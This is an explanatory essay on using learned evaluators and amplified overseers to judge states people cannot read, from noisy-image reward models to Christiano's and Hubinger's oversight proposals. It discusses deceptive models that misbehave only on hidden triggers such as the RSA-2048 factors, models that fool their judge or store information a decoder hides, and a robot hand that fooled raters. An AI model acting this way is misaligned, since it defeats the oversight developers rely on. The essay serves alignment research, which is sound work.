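# Using learned models of human judgment to label states that people cannot inspect

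## What does it mean to let a learned evaluator judge what people cannot read?

A learned evaluator is a trained model whose output is used in place of human judgment. AI developers mostly use such models to save time and money on work that people could do themselves if there were enough of them. Sometimes, though, developers use an evaluator to judge something that no person could judge, however much time or money they had.

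Researchers have done this in image generation. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app in which users typed a prompt, looked at two finished images and picked the better one or called a tie. The app gathered more than half a million of these choices. In *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2025) took pairs from that collection, added noise to both images and trained a model to tell which noisy version came from the winner. Although the users compared only finished pictures, this model scores pictures partway through generation, when a person would see mostly noise. Zhang, Da and colleagues then used its scores to train the generator.

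### From choices to scores

The model in this example is a reward model, a learned evaluator that gives each object a single number, usually after training on human choices between pairs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues popularised the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They found that in some domains people could compare two things more easily than they could score one. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and typically chose between them within three to five seconds. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

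Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a hidden strength p for every item and takes the chance that a judge prefers A to B to be p_A / (p_A + p_B). Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network's output, so one writes each strength as exp(r), where the score r can be any number. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) then gives the usual form:

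P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose image A scores 3 and image B scores 2. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 103 and 102 also give 73% because only the gap counts, so a single score means nothing without another to compare it with. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

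Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the penalty, and less probable choices cause larger adjustments. A vote for A raises the gap in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model had assigned to B, while a vote for B lowers it in proportion to 0.73. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A, these adjustments cancel at a gap of about 1.

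A score measures how consistently people choose one option over another, which can differ a good deal from how much better that option is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example. Raters always see that option A is worth 1. They see that option B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merits and rate it 0. They therefore choose A 60% of the time, and A gets the higher score, although B is worth at least 4 on average.

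It also matters whose choices the evaluator learns from. Casper and colleagues cite three projects in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. A reward model is usually trained on all the annotators' choices pooled together. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score depends on whom the developers sampled, how they modelled the labels and which penalty they minimised. High accuracy should be interpreted with this in mind. The scorer that Kirstain and colleagues trained on finished images matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing (the scoring rule gives half a point for some ties). The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they did not know what the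 user had wanted from the prompt. The model predicted users' choices better than other people who did not know those users, which is a real achievement but a narrower one than "superhuman" suggests.

### Simulated raters

A simulated rater is a language model asked in a written prompt to give the verdict a human rater would give. It does not need to be trained on human choices for the task. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of chatbot answers and found that it agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66%). But a single prompt produced none of the usual human inconsistency, and training methods behaved differently with it than with people. The researchers therefore used a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from different models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of the verdicts at random.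 The pool cost about a fiftieth as much as human annotation.

More recent figures are better but still short of human agreement. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59 against the majority human vote, while human experts averaged 0.72 with each other. The slightly older GPT-5.4 rose from 0.40 to 0.48 after the researchers added one sentence asking for conservative judgments. The instruction is therefore part of the evaluator, since changing its wording changes the verdicts.

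Most simulated raters aim to predict a consensus. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts a particular annotator's next choice by giving a language model some of that person's past choices, in some versions with the person's own explanations. This beat a generic simulated rater by up to 9.9 percentage points, and the explanations helped most. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a further weakness of testing a model by its agreement with people. If the human raters had no real opinion on a question and picked something anyway, the model's agreement with them shows very little.

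Much of what a reward model captures about human judgment comes from the choices that developers fitted it to, while a simulated rater relies on its general training and whatever the instruction adds. The more important difference here is what they can take as input. A reward model can score anything that a network can process, including a bare list of numbers, provided someone can attach training labels to such lists. A simulated rater needs text or pictures, though it can process far more text than a person can.

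The two kinds of evaluator overlap, and so do their names. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classes prompted language models as the most common kind of "generative reward model". *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid, a language model trained on preference pairs to write out the differences between two answers before choosing one. Averaged over two standard tests, the larger version picked the preferred answer 81.1% of the time, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o working from a prompt alone and 79.1% for the best purely numerical reward model in the comparison. The prompted models tested date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. But the gaps are small, and the choice between the two kinds will probably depend on their inputs and outputs more often than on their accuracy.

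### Three obstacles to inspection

People may be unable to judge something for quite different reasons, and discussions of oversight often run them together.

People may be unable to read something because it is too large. The text used to train a language model can run to trillions of words. A person could read any page of it, but reading one trillion words at 250 words a minute, without sleeping, would take about 7,600 years. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes a related problem with what a model has learned from such text. Overseers would need access to all of that knowledge to understand the consequences of the model's suggestions, but developers can only train the model directly on questions that people can answer.

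The object may also be in a form that people do not read. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, represents a standard picture internally as 16,384 numbers. Someone could read them all in an afternoon and still have no idea whether the picture would be good. The same is true of a latent vector, a list of numbers inside a network that represents an input or a step of computation.

In other cases, people can see what they are judging but not a fact that matters. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, working from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The raters could see each image clearly but could not see depth, so the hand learned to move between them and the object, where it appeared to be reaching for the object.

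When either of the first two obstacles prevents people from labeling an object, an evaluator supplies the label instead. An unreadable state is an object that no person can judge because of its size or form. When facts are hidden, people can still give labels, but some of those labels are wrong, and an evaluator fitted to them will tend to reproduce the errors. Summaries or a large team of readers might help with a huge text but not with a vector, which needs translating first. A second camera would have shown whether the robotic hand was touching the object, while more time with the same images would not. The obstacles can also occur together, since a vector inside the robot's controller might encode whether the hand is really touching the object.

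### The chain from human judgment to machine label

Methods that use learned evaluators on unreadable states share a sequence of four steps:

1. A person judges readable objects.
2. A model learns those judgments.
3. That model labels unreadable states.
4. Another model trains on the labels.

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind most chatbots, developers collect human feedback, fit a reward model to it, and train the system to score well. The reward model scores the same kind of thing that people judged. Christiano's contractors saw a tiny share of the robot's behaviour, but they could have watched any other clip if someone had doubted its score. People can't make that check when the states are unreadable, so they need some other reason to trust the labels.

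The chain can fail in what the evaluator learned, in how far that learning extends, and in what optimisation does to it.

Casper and colleagues note that many different scoring rules can fit the same set of human choices, even with unlimited data. For example, a rule that favours long, neatly formatted answers may predict raters' choices quite well. Chen and colleagues warn that an evaluator trained only to pick the right winner can rely on such cues and then produce plausible reasons for its choices. The evaluator may also have learned what a rater would believe instead of what is true, and the difference shows only in cases like the robotic hand, where raters believe something false.

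Even a well-fitted evaluator may not generalize to unfamiliar objects. In *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested image evaluators on 54,170 pairs that people had compared. At a noise level of 0.8, on a scale where 1 is pure noise, the best evaluator of noisy images matched the human choice 68.3% of the time, averaged over four test sets. The best evaluator of clean images matched it 74.8% of the time, and chance is 50%. The two models also differ in design, so noise may not explain the whole gap. The researchers could measure this gap because every noisy image came from a finished one that people had already judged. A vector halfway through a computation may have no such counterpart.

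Optimisation makes matters worse, because a model trained on the evaluator's scores will find the objects that the evaluator overrates. Feng and colleagues give an example of an older method, which directly adjusts an image generator to raise a reward model's score on finished pictures. For one generator, the score rose from 9.89 to 12.00, while a separate automatic measure of picture quality fell from 72.9 to 56.8. Developers can look at spoiled pictures, see that something has gone wrong and stop the training, but if the objects were unreadable, they would see only the rising score.

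## Which oversight proposals need judgments about unreadable objects?

Years before anyone trained a reward model on noisy images, Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on learning from human choices, was designing oversight methods that required judgments about things nobody could read. One design involved notes that might run to trillions of words, another the private codes in which an AI system stores what it has seen, and a third a network's behaviour in situations that nobody can set up in advance. These are designs on paper, but they show fairly clearly where a person can no longer judge and what would have to replace that person's judgment.

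In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into two parts. The first is oversight, which is hard because people often can't tell whether a system's actions were good by looking at them. The second is avoiding catastrophes, since a system that does well on average may still occasionally fail disastrously. Learning the prior and approval-maximising representations are attempts to solve the oversight problem, and relaxed adversarial training is an attempt to prevent rare catastrophes.

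### The amplified human as judge

In all of these designs, the judge that takes over is an amplified human, meaning a person helped by many AI assistants or a model trained to imitate such a team. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines the amplified human as a procedure, Amp(M), in which a person answers a question while consulting a model M. For example, someone judging whether a long engineering report is sound could ask one copy of M about each chapter. Developers then train M to imitate the person's assisted answers. This makes M a better assistant, so the next round of answers should be better too. With unlimited data and perfect training, M would eventually match an enormous tree of people who consult one another.

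Amplification only works if people can split hard questions into easier ones. Hubinger points out that it will fail on any problem that needs a flash of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. He adds in a footnote that the model M can take the person's place a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is confident, and he considers the result effectively the same. On many questions, the "amplified human" would then be a simulated rater consulting copies of itself, with no person involved.

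Christiano's designs can also use debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The models cite short passages from a large body of material, so the person never has to read the rest.

### Learning the prior

Developers often train a model on one set of data and use it on another. The first set may not settle which of several rules the model should apply to the second, and the rule a network does apply depends on accidents, such as which solution the training program finds most easily. In 2020 Christiano proposed choosing the rule using people's sense of what is plausible instead. He called this learning the prior. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, used photographs of dogs to explain a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

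In her example, every husky in the labelled photos is on snow, while some of the huskies in the new photos are on grass. A network could learn that huskies are large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs, or that a photo with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules work on the labelled photos, but the second fails when the husky is on grass. Most people would reject the second rule at once, even if they had never heard of huskies.

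The method looks for a set of written notes, z, that makes this total as high as possible:

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Prior(z) is how plausible a person finds the notes before looking at any photos. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who took the notes as true would give to the correct label y for photo x, and the sum runs over all the labelled photos. Both terms come from human judgment. Logarithms of probabilities are zero for a certainty and more negative for less likely things, so −3 means about 1 in 20 and −12 about 1 in 160,000. With some invented numbers:

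| Notes | Log prior | Fit to the photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky is a large, wolf-like dog" | −3 | −10 | −13 |
| "A husky photo has a white lower half" | −12 | −9.5 | −21.5 |

The snow rule fits the photos slightly better, so a method based only on fit would select it. Adding the prior puts the wolf-like dog ahead by 8.5, or odds of roughly 5,000 to 1.

However, the prior counts only once, while every photo adds to the fit. If the snow rule's advantage of 0.5 came from 100 photos, a similar set of 1,800 would give it an advantage of 9, enough to cancel the difference in priors. Human judgment therefore helps most when the data provide little evidence about which rule is right. It can't outweigh a large dataset that consistently favours a bad rule over a sensible one.

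Barnes's procedure runs as follows:

1. People judge how plausible various notes are, and how likely a label is if the notes are true. Two models learn to imitate these judgments.
2. A search program uses the two models to find the notes with the highest total. People keep judging new candidates as the search moves, and the developers retrain the models on those judgments.
3. People read the winning notes and use them to label a random sample of the new photos.
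4. A third model learns from that sample and labels the rest.

People have already applied the notes to an unfamiliar kind of photo, dogs on grass, so the third model only has to fill in more answers of the same kind and never has to extend a rule to new kinds of photos itself. The notes score well only if people who rely on them predict the labels well. If a model were instead asked for a prediction along with an explanation, it could attach a sensible explanation to a prediction it had made in some other way.

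At this scale the learned evaluators only save labour, since people could check any score themselves, but the scores still pose a practical problem. Barnes thinks it unreasonable to ask people for probabilities directly, so her labellers would compare pairs of notes, or pairs of labelled examples, and the models would learn from their choices. As with any reward model, the gaps between scores would reflect how consistently people choose, and the two sets of comparisons may produce scores on different scales. In the husky example, shrinking the prior scores to a twentieth of their size would make the snow rule win.

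### When the notes outgrow the reader

Notes about dog breeds might fill a few pages, but notes containing everything a capable network has learned would be far longer. Barnes observes that writing down what a vision model knows about images would take an extremely long text, and that some knowledge may be almost impossible to put into words. Diagrams could help with dogs, but it is less clear what would help someone follow instructions about how proteins fold. Christiano thought the text might need to be many orders of magnitude larger than the model that uses it.

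His answer was to have a second model produce pieces of the text on request, without ever writing out the whole text. Asking for word number 5,000,000, for example, would return that word. An amplified human could then look up whatever is relevant to a question. Without such notes, the amplified human would have to go back through the training data each time a question depended on it, which could mean reading the whole dataset at several points in a single debate.

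Judging the prior is harder than labeling a photo, which requires looking up only the notes on similar dogs. Someone has to judge how plausible the notes are as a whole, and they can't look that up. Suppose the notes contain a million independent claims. If each is 99.999% likely to be true, the log prior is about −10. If each is only 99.998% likely, it is about −20. Nobody could tell those two probabilities apart for a single claim, but the resulting difference in the log prior is larger than the whole margin in the husky example. Real claims also depend on one another in complicated ways, so adding up separate judgments would not be enough even if each were perfect.

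One suggested remedy is to ask the amplified human only whether a change makes the notes more or less plausible. This question is much easier, and the answers give a search program nearly everything it needs to improve the notes. But the search still produces a document that no one has judged as a whole.

One reader of the proposal asked Christiano whether the amplified human brings back the problem it was supposed to solve. The assistants are trained models, so if developers train them on the old data and then use them to help people judge the new data, the result again depends on how a network generalises. Christiano replied that developers should train separate assistants for the two sets, or train the same ones on both. The assistants then don't have to generalise from one dataset to the other, but developers have to run the amplification process on the new questions as well.

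### Codes that people check through a decoder

Christiano preferred approval-maximising representations, a structure he had proposed earlier for a different purpose. He did not expect plain prose to work, because producing it would be too hard for the model.

The earlier problem concerned AI systems that choose actions by predicting what their overseers would approve of. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* explains the appeal of such a system, which would not lie to its overseers because they wouldn't want it to. But a system that runs for a long time has to store what it learns, and compact storage is usually unreadable. If overseers could approve only of things they understood, these systems would have to keep their memories in a form people can read, and would probably lose out to systems that didn't.

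In Christiano's first step, an encoder network turns a picture into a short code, and a decoder network turns the code back into a picture. The overseer compares the reconstruction with the original and judges whether it is good, without reading the code. Training on those judgments, with a limit on the length of the code, teaches the networks to keep what the overseer cares about and drop the rest.

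The same method applies to operations on codes, such as changing a scene from winter to summer while working only on its code. To produce a training example, developers decode a picture, have someone make the change, and encode the result. To grade the system's own attempt, they decode the codes from before and after the change and ask the overseer whether the second picture is a good summer version of the first. Christiano concluded that the overseer "has lost nothing" by working this way. That seems right only to the extent that the decoder shows everything in the code that later steps might use. If the system can store information in the code that the decoded picture leaves out, the overseer will approve the picture without seeing everything the system acts on.

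Decoding also tends to make things bigger. A single symbol in an efficient code might need many paragraphs of English to explain, so Christiano proposed a ladder of codes, each one a little denser than the last:

1. At the bottom are snippets of English that a person can read and understand in five seconds.
2. A message combines up to 1,000 snippets, arranged so that a snippet can refer to other messages.
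3. A person helped by an AI agent judges how well an encoder compresses such messages into single symbols of a denser code.
4. Developers train a more capable agent to work in that code. The person, now helped by this agent, judges the next compression, and so on.

Every symbol connects to something slightly simpler, and the chain ends in English. But a symbol two levels up can unpack into a million snippets, which would take 58 days to read at five seconds each, without sleep. One level higher, it would take about 158 years. Past the first level or so, a person could only spot-check branches, and the assisted judge would decide whether an encoding was faithful. The judge can't read the denser code either, so it sees only the decoded version, one level down.

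Christiano wrote that it was "completely unclear" whether the scheme was realistic. He claimed only that he saw no philosophical barrier to overseeing systems that use unreadable codes. I think that conclusion is about right.

Learning the prior would have a model store the notes as a tree and only ever unpack one step at a time. To make the search practical, Christiano then suggested searching over short latent vectors that tell the model which tree to produce. Developers would use amplification or debate to train one evaluator to estimate a vector's prior and another to predict labels from the vector, then pick the vector with the highest combined score. The first evaluator would completely replace the human judge, assigning a plausibility to a list of numbers where the method's first version had a person read a sentence about huskies.

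Christiano later moved away from this version. He argued that a network's weights are already a compressed record of its training data, and that the notes only need to compete with what the network learned. He therefore came to expect notes about the same size as the network and similar in structure, instead of a second model that outputs everything the first has learned. He also set aside the problem of readers' limited time and asked first whether someone with plenty of time could understand such notes. Geoffrey Irving, another researcher who wrote about the idea, reached a similar view in 2022, saying that a likely endpoint was that the notes would be the weights.

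Barnes had already described something close to this, a network with written annotations on its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". She compares this to a blind person labelling photos. Written instructions would have to go through each picture pixel by pixel, but reliable detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats would make the task manageable. But someone could falsely label the snow detector "husky" and still get perfect results on the original photos. A person might notice that this "husky" signal fires without any contribution from ears, tail or coat, and give the annotation a low prior. That is plausible with a few dozen parts, but with billions of weights the person would again need an amplified judge. Barnes says it is unclear what annotations would let anyone understand a computation that well.

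### Failures too rare to appear in the labels

Even if all of this worked and people could produce good labels for a random sample of the new questions, a commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that the final model could still be dangerous. Suppose it learns from N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. It can't tell training from use, but it could give a catastrophic answer at random, with probability 1 in 10N on each question. There is then about a 90% chance that no such answer appears during training and about a 63% chance that at least one appears afterwards.

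Christiano agreed that sampling from the same pool limits how bad the answers are on average, and that developers need something else for failures too rare to show up in training. But he replied that without good labels they were not "even in the game". Searching for bad behaviour is pointless if nobody can recognise it, and before this method developers could not count on the right behaviour even on average.

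The reply is fair, but it relies heavily on the other method. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which Evan Hubinger wrote in 2019 while working with Christiano, shows how little a clean record proves. If every failure rate is equally likely at the start, and a model completes n training steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next m steps is m / (m + n + 1). If the model answers ten times as many new questions as it had labels in training, that chance is about 91%. Keeping it to 1% would limit the model to about 10,000 new answers after a million without a failure. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative, and developers may well have reasons to expect lower failure rates, but those reasons have to come from something other than the clean record.

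### Relaxed adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make a model behave badly, and developers train the model to do better on them. But some inputs are impossible to produce in advance. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains those factors would pass every test, because the adversary would have to factor the number to catch it. Hubinger also used the example of an input containing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem when he wrote. RSA-2048 certainly has factors, but he could not assume that such a proof existed, so an adversary could not even show that any input would make the model misbehave.

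Christiano proposed making the adversary's task easier by letting it describe an input instead of producing one, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description.

"Unacceptably" has a narrow meaning here. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful, while deceiving the overseer probably isn't. Christiano wanted a standard under which developers could be happy with any model that always behaved acceptably and did well on average, and which would not make training much harder. He then set two conditions for the descriptions:

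- It must still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every description the adversary may use.
- If there is a description on which the model behaves unacceptably, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

The conditions conflict, because allowing more descriptions helps the adversary, but some descriptions are unfair to any model. No model could pass a test on "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", because the description already includes the failure it is supposed to reveal. Christiano would therefore have restricted which descriptions were allowed.

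Hubinger begins with a simple version, in which the amplified human does both jobs. Developers ask Amp(M) for a description on which M is particularly likely to behave unacceptably, then ask whether M is in fact unacceptable on it. The penalty is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 otherwise. His improved version allows almost any description and weighs it by how likely it is to matter:

penalty = P(a real input fits the description) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given that it fits)

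Both probabilities are the amplified human's estimates for the inputs M will receive in use. Suppose it thinks that 20% of real inputs will contain a date of 2030 or later, and that M would behave unacceptably on 1% of those. The penalty is then 0.002. Suppose it also thinks that one input in 100 million will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and that M would behave unacceptably on 90% of those. That penalty is 0.000000009, so the adversary does better with the date, and training concentrates on the more likely problem.

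A tiny penalty per input can still be a problem for a widely used system. Over ten billion inputs, the second description would lead to about 90 failures. Hubinger gives a variant that applies to the whole deployment instead of a single input and would detect this problem.

The description is in ordinary English that anyone can read, but a person can't judge how a large network would behave on inputs that don't exist yet. They can't run the test or work out the answer by looking at the weights. Hubinger argues that the amplified human has a real chance of judging this, because it only has to consider features that M can detect, and a judge built by amplifying M should have whatever information M has. The judge would also need to see inside M. By default it should be unsure about a network it doesn't understand, so an opaque model would still be penalized. In his view, the hardest requirement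 is that some model must both perform competitively and be transparent enough to convince the judge that it is safe.

Christiano had another reason to think that looking inside a network could work. Training builds skill only in the parts of the network that do something on the training data. A failure that takes skill must therefore use machinery that was already running during training, though under different conditions. An overseer could look for that machinery on ordinary inputs, without knowing what triggers the failure.

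The judge's independence is a weaker point, because M helps to propose the descriptions, estimate the probabilities and decide what counts as unacceptable. M is therefore largely overseeing itself, and if it is already untrustworthy, Amp(M) may be too. Hubinger suggests building the judge from an older version of M that developers still trust. If that version can reliably check the next 100 training steps, a binary search can find the step where the behaviour first went wrong in about seven checks, and developers can retrain from just before it.

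A reader also objected that any training on the judge's verdict could produce a model that merely satisfies the judge, making bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He hoped the judge would only have to work until it had steered training away from deceptive models. Developers would then be dealing with a model that fits a flawed signal, rather than one that is trying to fool them. He thought the problem of a flawed signal was solvable, perhaps by having the judge check for some simpler property that rules out deception. But if the judge missed the first signs of deception, developers would still face a model that is trying to fool them.

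### What researchers have tried

None of the three proposals appears to have been fully tested at scale by late 2026. Barnes described imitative generalisation as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and later discussion has mostly been about what form the notes could take. The wider problem also remains open. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses "scalable oversight" to mean aligning models smarter than people, and in August 2026 Anthropic still gave scalable oversight as an example of research that is hard to supervise, unlike problems with public benchmarks.

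The closest method in regular use is latent adversarial training, which also doesn't require the adversary to find a real input. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that the adversary changes the numbers inside the network directly, so it can expose a weakness without knowing what text would trigger it. The paper applies the method to the fourth layer of Llama 2 7B, a fairly small language model from 2023. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the adversary pushes a model's internal state towards agreeing with an undesirable statement about its personality, and training then teaches the model to disagree anyway.

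*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives the settings for a version meant to stop models from leaking information. The adversary alters the internal state at four depths of the network, in eight small steps, and moves it a distance of at most 2.0. The researchers then train the model to make the leak unlikely even under the worst change the adversary found. They used three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

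These experiments avoid the difficult judgment. Nobody has to rate the unreadable altered internal states, because the researchers decided beforehand which output was wrong. The distance limit replaces the overseer's estimate of how likely an input is. Using the limit takes much less work, but a state within a distance of 2.0 may correspond to no possible input, while a real trigger may lie outside it. The method also requires someone to name a bad output in advance, which is hard for the subtler kinds of deception that worried Hubinger.

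*Foundation Models for Oversight* comes closer to supplying the missing judge. It proposes training a model to predict how another model will behave after some change, such as a new prompt, further training or a direct adjustment to its internal state. Short Python programs describe each change and the measurement to make afterwards, which should let developers generate a large and varied training set. The predictor could estimate how likely a model is to misbehave under given conditions, which is half of Hubinger's penalty. However, its training labels would come from running the other model, which is impossible on inputs nobody can produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

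## How does a label get from something people can judge to something they cannot?

Christiano and Hubinger wanted an amplified human to assess the unreadable object. Working systems instead use label transfer, which gives an unreadable state the label of a readable object linked to it. A noisy image can get its label from the finished picture underneath the noise, and a vector in the middle of a computation can get its label from the computation's final answer. Nobody inspects the state itself, so the label is unreliable if the link is weak.

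### Adding noise to a judged picture

The noisy-image evaluator in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* uses about the simplest link there is: a user's choice between two Pick-a-Pic images still counts after both receive noise. Zhang, Da and colleagues add the noise to the internal code that the generator works in, and they add as much as a picture would normally contain at a randomly chosen step of generation:

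x_t = √a · x_0 + √(1 − a) · ε

Here x_0 is the code of the finished picture and ε is random noise. The number a is close to 0 when generation starts and close to 1 when it ends. At a = 0.01, the mixture contains the picture at 10% strength and the noise at 99.5%.

The evaluator, which they call the Latent Reward Model, is built from parts of an image generator, since generators already take noisy codes as input. Training uses the Bradley-Terry penalty again, with S_w and S_l as the scores of the noisy winner and the noisy loser:

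penalty = −log [ exp(S_w) / (exp(S_w) + exp(S_l)) ]

It does not include the amount of noise, so for the same two scores, the user's choice counts as much when noise hides nearly everything as when the noise is barely visible.

In one sense the label is correct at any noise level, because the noisy picture did come from the winner. But when developers train a generator, they use the score to judge a noisy picture that has no finished version yet. This use also assumes, as Zhang, Da and colleagues state explicitly, that if people prefer A to B, A remains the preferred one after both receive equal noise.

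A user's choice between two images can be wrong for the noisy versions of those images. Suppose a user picks image A for its fine detail, although image B fits the prompt better. Heavy noise removes much of A's advantage in detail, so the noisy version of B may be the better starting point for a picture.

To find out how common such pairs are, they ran three automatic scorers over Pick-a-Pic. One scores aesthetic quality, and the other two, CLIP Score and VQAScore, score how well a picture matches its prompt. In nearly half of the pairs, the winner had a lower aesthetic score than the loser, and in around 40% it scored lower on each measure of text match. In over 70%, the winner scored lower on aesthetics, CLIP Score or both.

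The 70% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The two scorers are learned models too, and on held-out Pick-a-Pic pairs the aesthetic scorer agreed with the user's choice only 54% of the time and CLIP Score 62%. Replacing both scorers with coin flips would have put 75% of winners behind on at least one score. Many winners probably do have mixed strengths, but some of the conflict must come from the scorers' errors. Nobody asked people to compare the noisy versions, and at high noise they could hardly have answered.

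### Choosing which choices to keep

Zhang, Da and colleagues responded by discarding most of the human choices. They kept a pair only if the winner scored at least as well as the loser on both measures of text match and no more than 0.5 points worse on aesthetics. This left 168,539 of 511,840 pairs, or 33%. They reasoned that a picture that wins on every measure should still win after noise has removed some of its advantages.

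They also tried a stricter filter, which allowed no aesthetic deficit, and a looser one, which allowed a full point. For each version, they measured the correlation between the evaluator's score gaps and those of the other scorers (1 would be perfect agreement), then used the evaluator to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. GenEval, in the last column, checks whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

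| Filter | Pairs kept | Correlation with aesthetics | Correlation with CLIP Score | Aesthetic score after training | GenEval after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 0.13 | 0.23 | 5.77 | 45.7 |
| Strict | 101,573 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 6.39 | 45.8 |
| Chosen | 168,539 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 5.95 | 48.4 |
| Loose | 201,885 | −0.12 | 0.45 | 5.75 | 48.6 |

Although the same users made all of these choices, the evaluator trained with the strict filter scores pictures mainly on looks, while the one trained with the loose filter gives slightly higher scores to uglier pictures. The filter therefore affects which of the users' tastes the evaluator learns, in addition to removing pairs whose order noise might change. The chosen version of the filter gave the best result on PickScore, a scorer that Kirstain and colleagues had fitted to choices from the same app. The method thus used learned evaluators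 to select which human choices to train on, and another learned evaluator to compare the filters.

The final pictures improved. During training, the generator produced four candidate next states from the same noisy state, and the evaluator scored all four. If the best and worst scores were far enough apart, the generator learned to favour the best candidate. Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 42.6 to 48.4 on GenEval, and the larger SDXL rose from 49.4 to 59.3. Five experts also compared pictures for 200 prompts and preferred the results to those of two rival methods for overall quality, visual appeal and fit to the prompt, though the advantage on fit was small. Because the experts judged finished pictures, their preferences are the best evidence that the transferred labels were useful on average, but they can't show whether any particular label was right.

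The labels helped most on the noisiest states, where they would be hardest for a person to check. When Zhang, Da and colleagues trained only on steps 750 to 950 of a 1,000-step scale, where pictures are mostly noise, the GenEval score reached 48.3, almost the full gain. Training only on steps 0 to 200, where pictures are nearly finished, gave 40.1, which is worse than no training. The researchers suggest that the generator settles layout and style early and adds texture later.

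The evaluator built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not transfer to a generator with a different internal code. It raised the GenEval score of version 2.1, which uses the same code, from 48.6 to 56.0, but lowered the score of SDXL, which compresses pictures differently, from 49.4 to 40.9. An evaluator that reads the compressed code has to learn people's preferences again for each new code, even though the preferences themselves stay the same.

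### Keeping the choice but lowering the confidence

Another way to handle noise is to keep all the choices but treat them as less certain when the picture is harder to see. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with an evaluator called DiNa-LRM.

They use the Thurstone model, an older relative of Bradley-Terry. It assumes that a judge's impression of a picture equals the picture's score r plus a random error from a bell curve, and that the judge picks whichever picture makes the better impression. If each error has variance v, the chance that the judge picks A over B is

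P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(2v) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Liu and colleagues let the variance grow with the noise:

v(t) = k · σ(t)² + σ_u²

The baseline σ_u accounts for people's inconsistency about clean pictures, and k sets how fast noise adds to it. In this setup, the noise level σ(t) equals t, which runs from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise, k is set to 2, and σ_u is set to 0.1.

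At t = 0, the variance is 0.01, a 0.5 difference between two pictures' scores is 3.5 standard deviations, and the model is almost certain which picture the person will choose. At t = 0.5, the variance is 0.51, and the same difference is only half a standard deviation. The last column below gives the training penalty if the person chose the lower-scoring picture. Liu and colleagues use a penalty of 1 − √p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so the penalty cannot exceed 1.

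| Noise level t | Variance | Predicted preference | Penalty if the person chose the other picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 99.98% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 69% | 0.44 |
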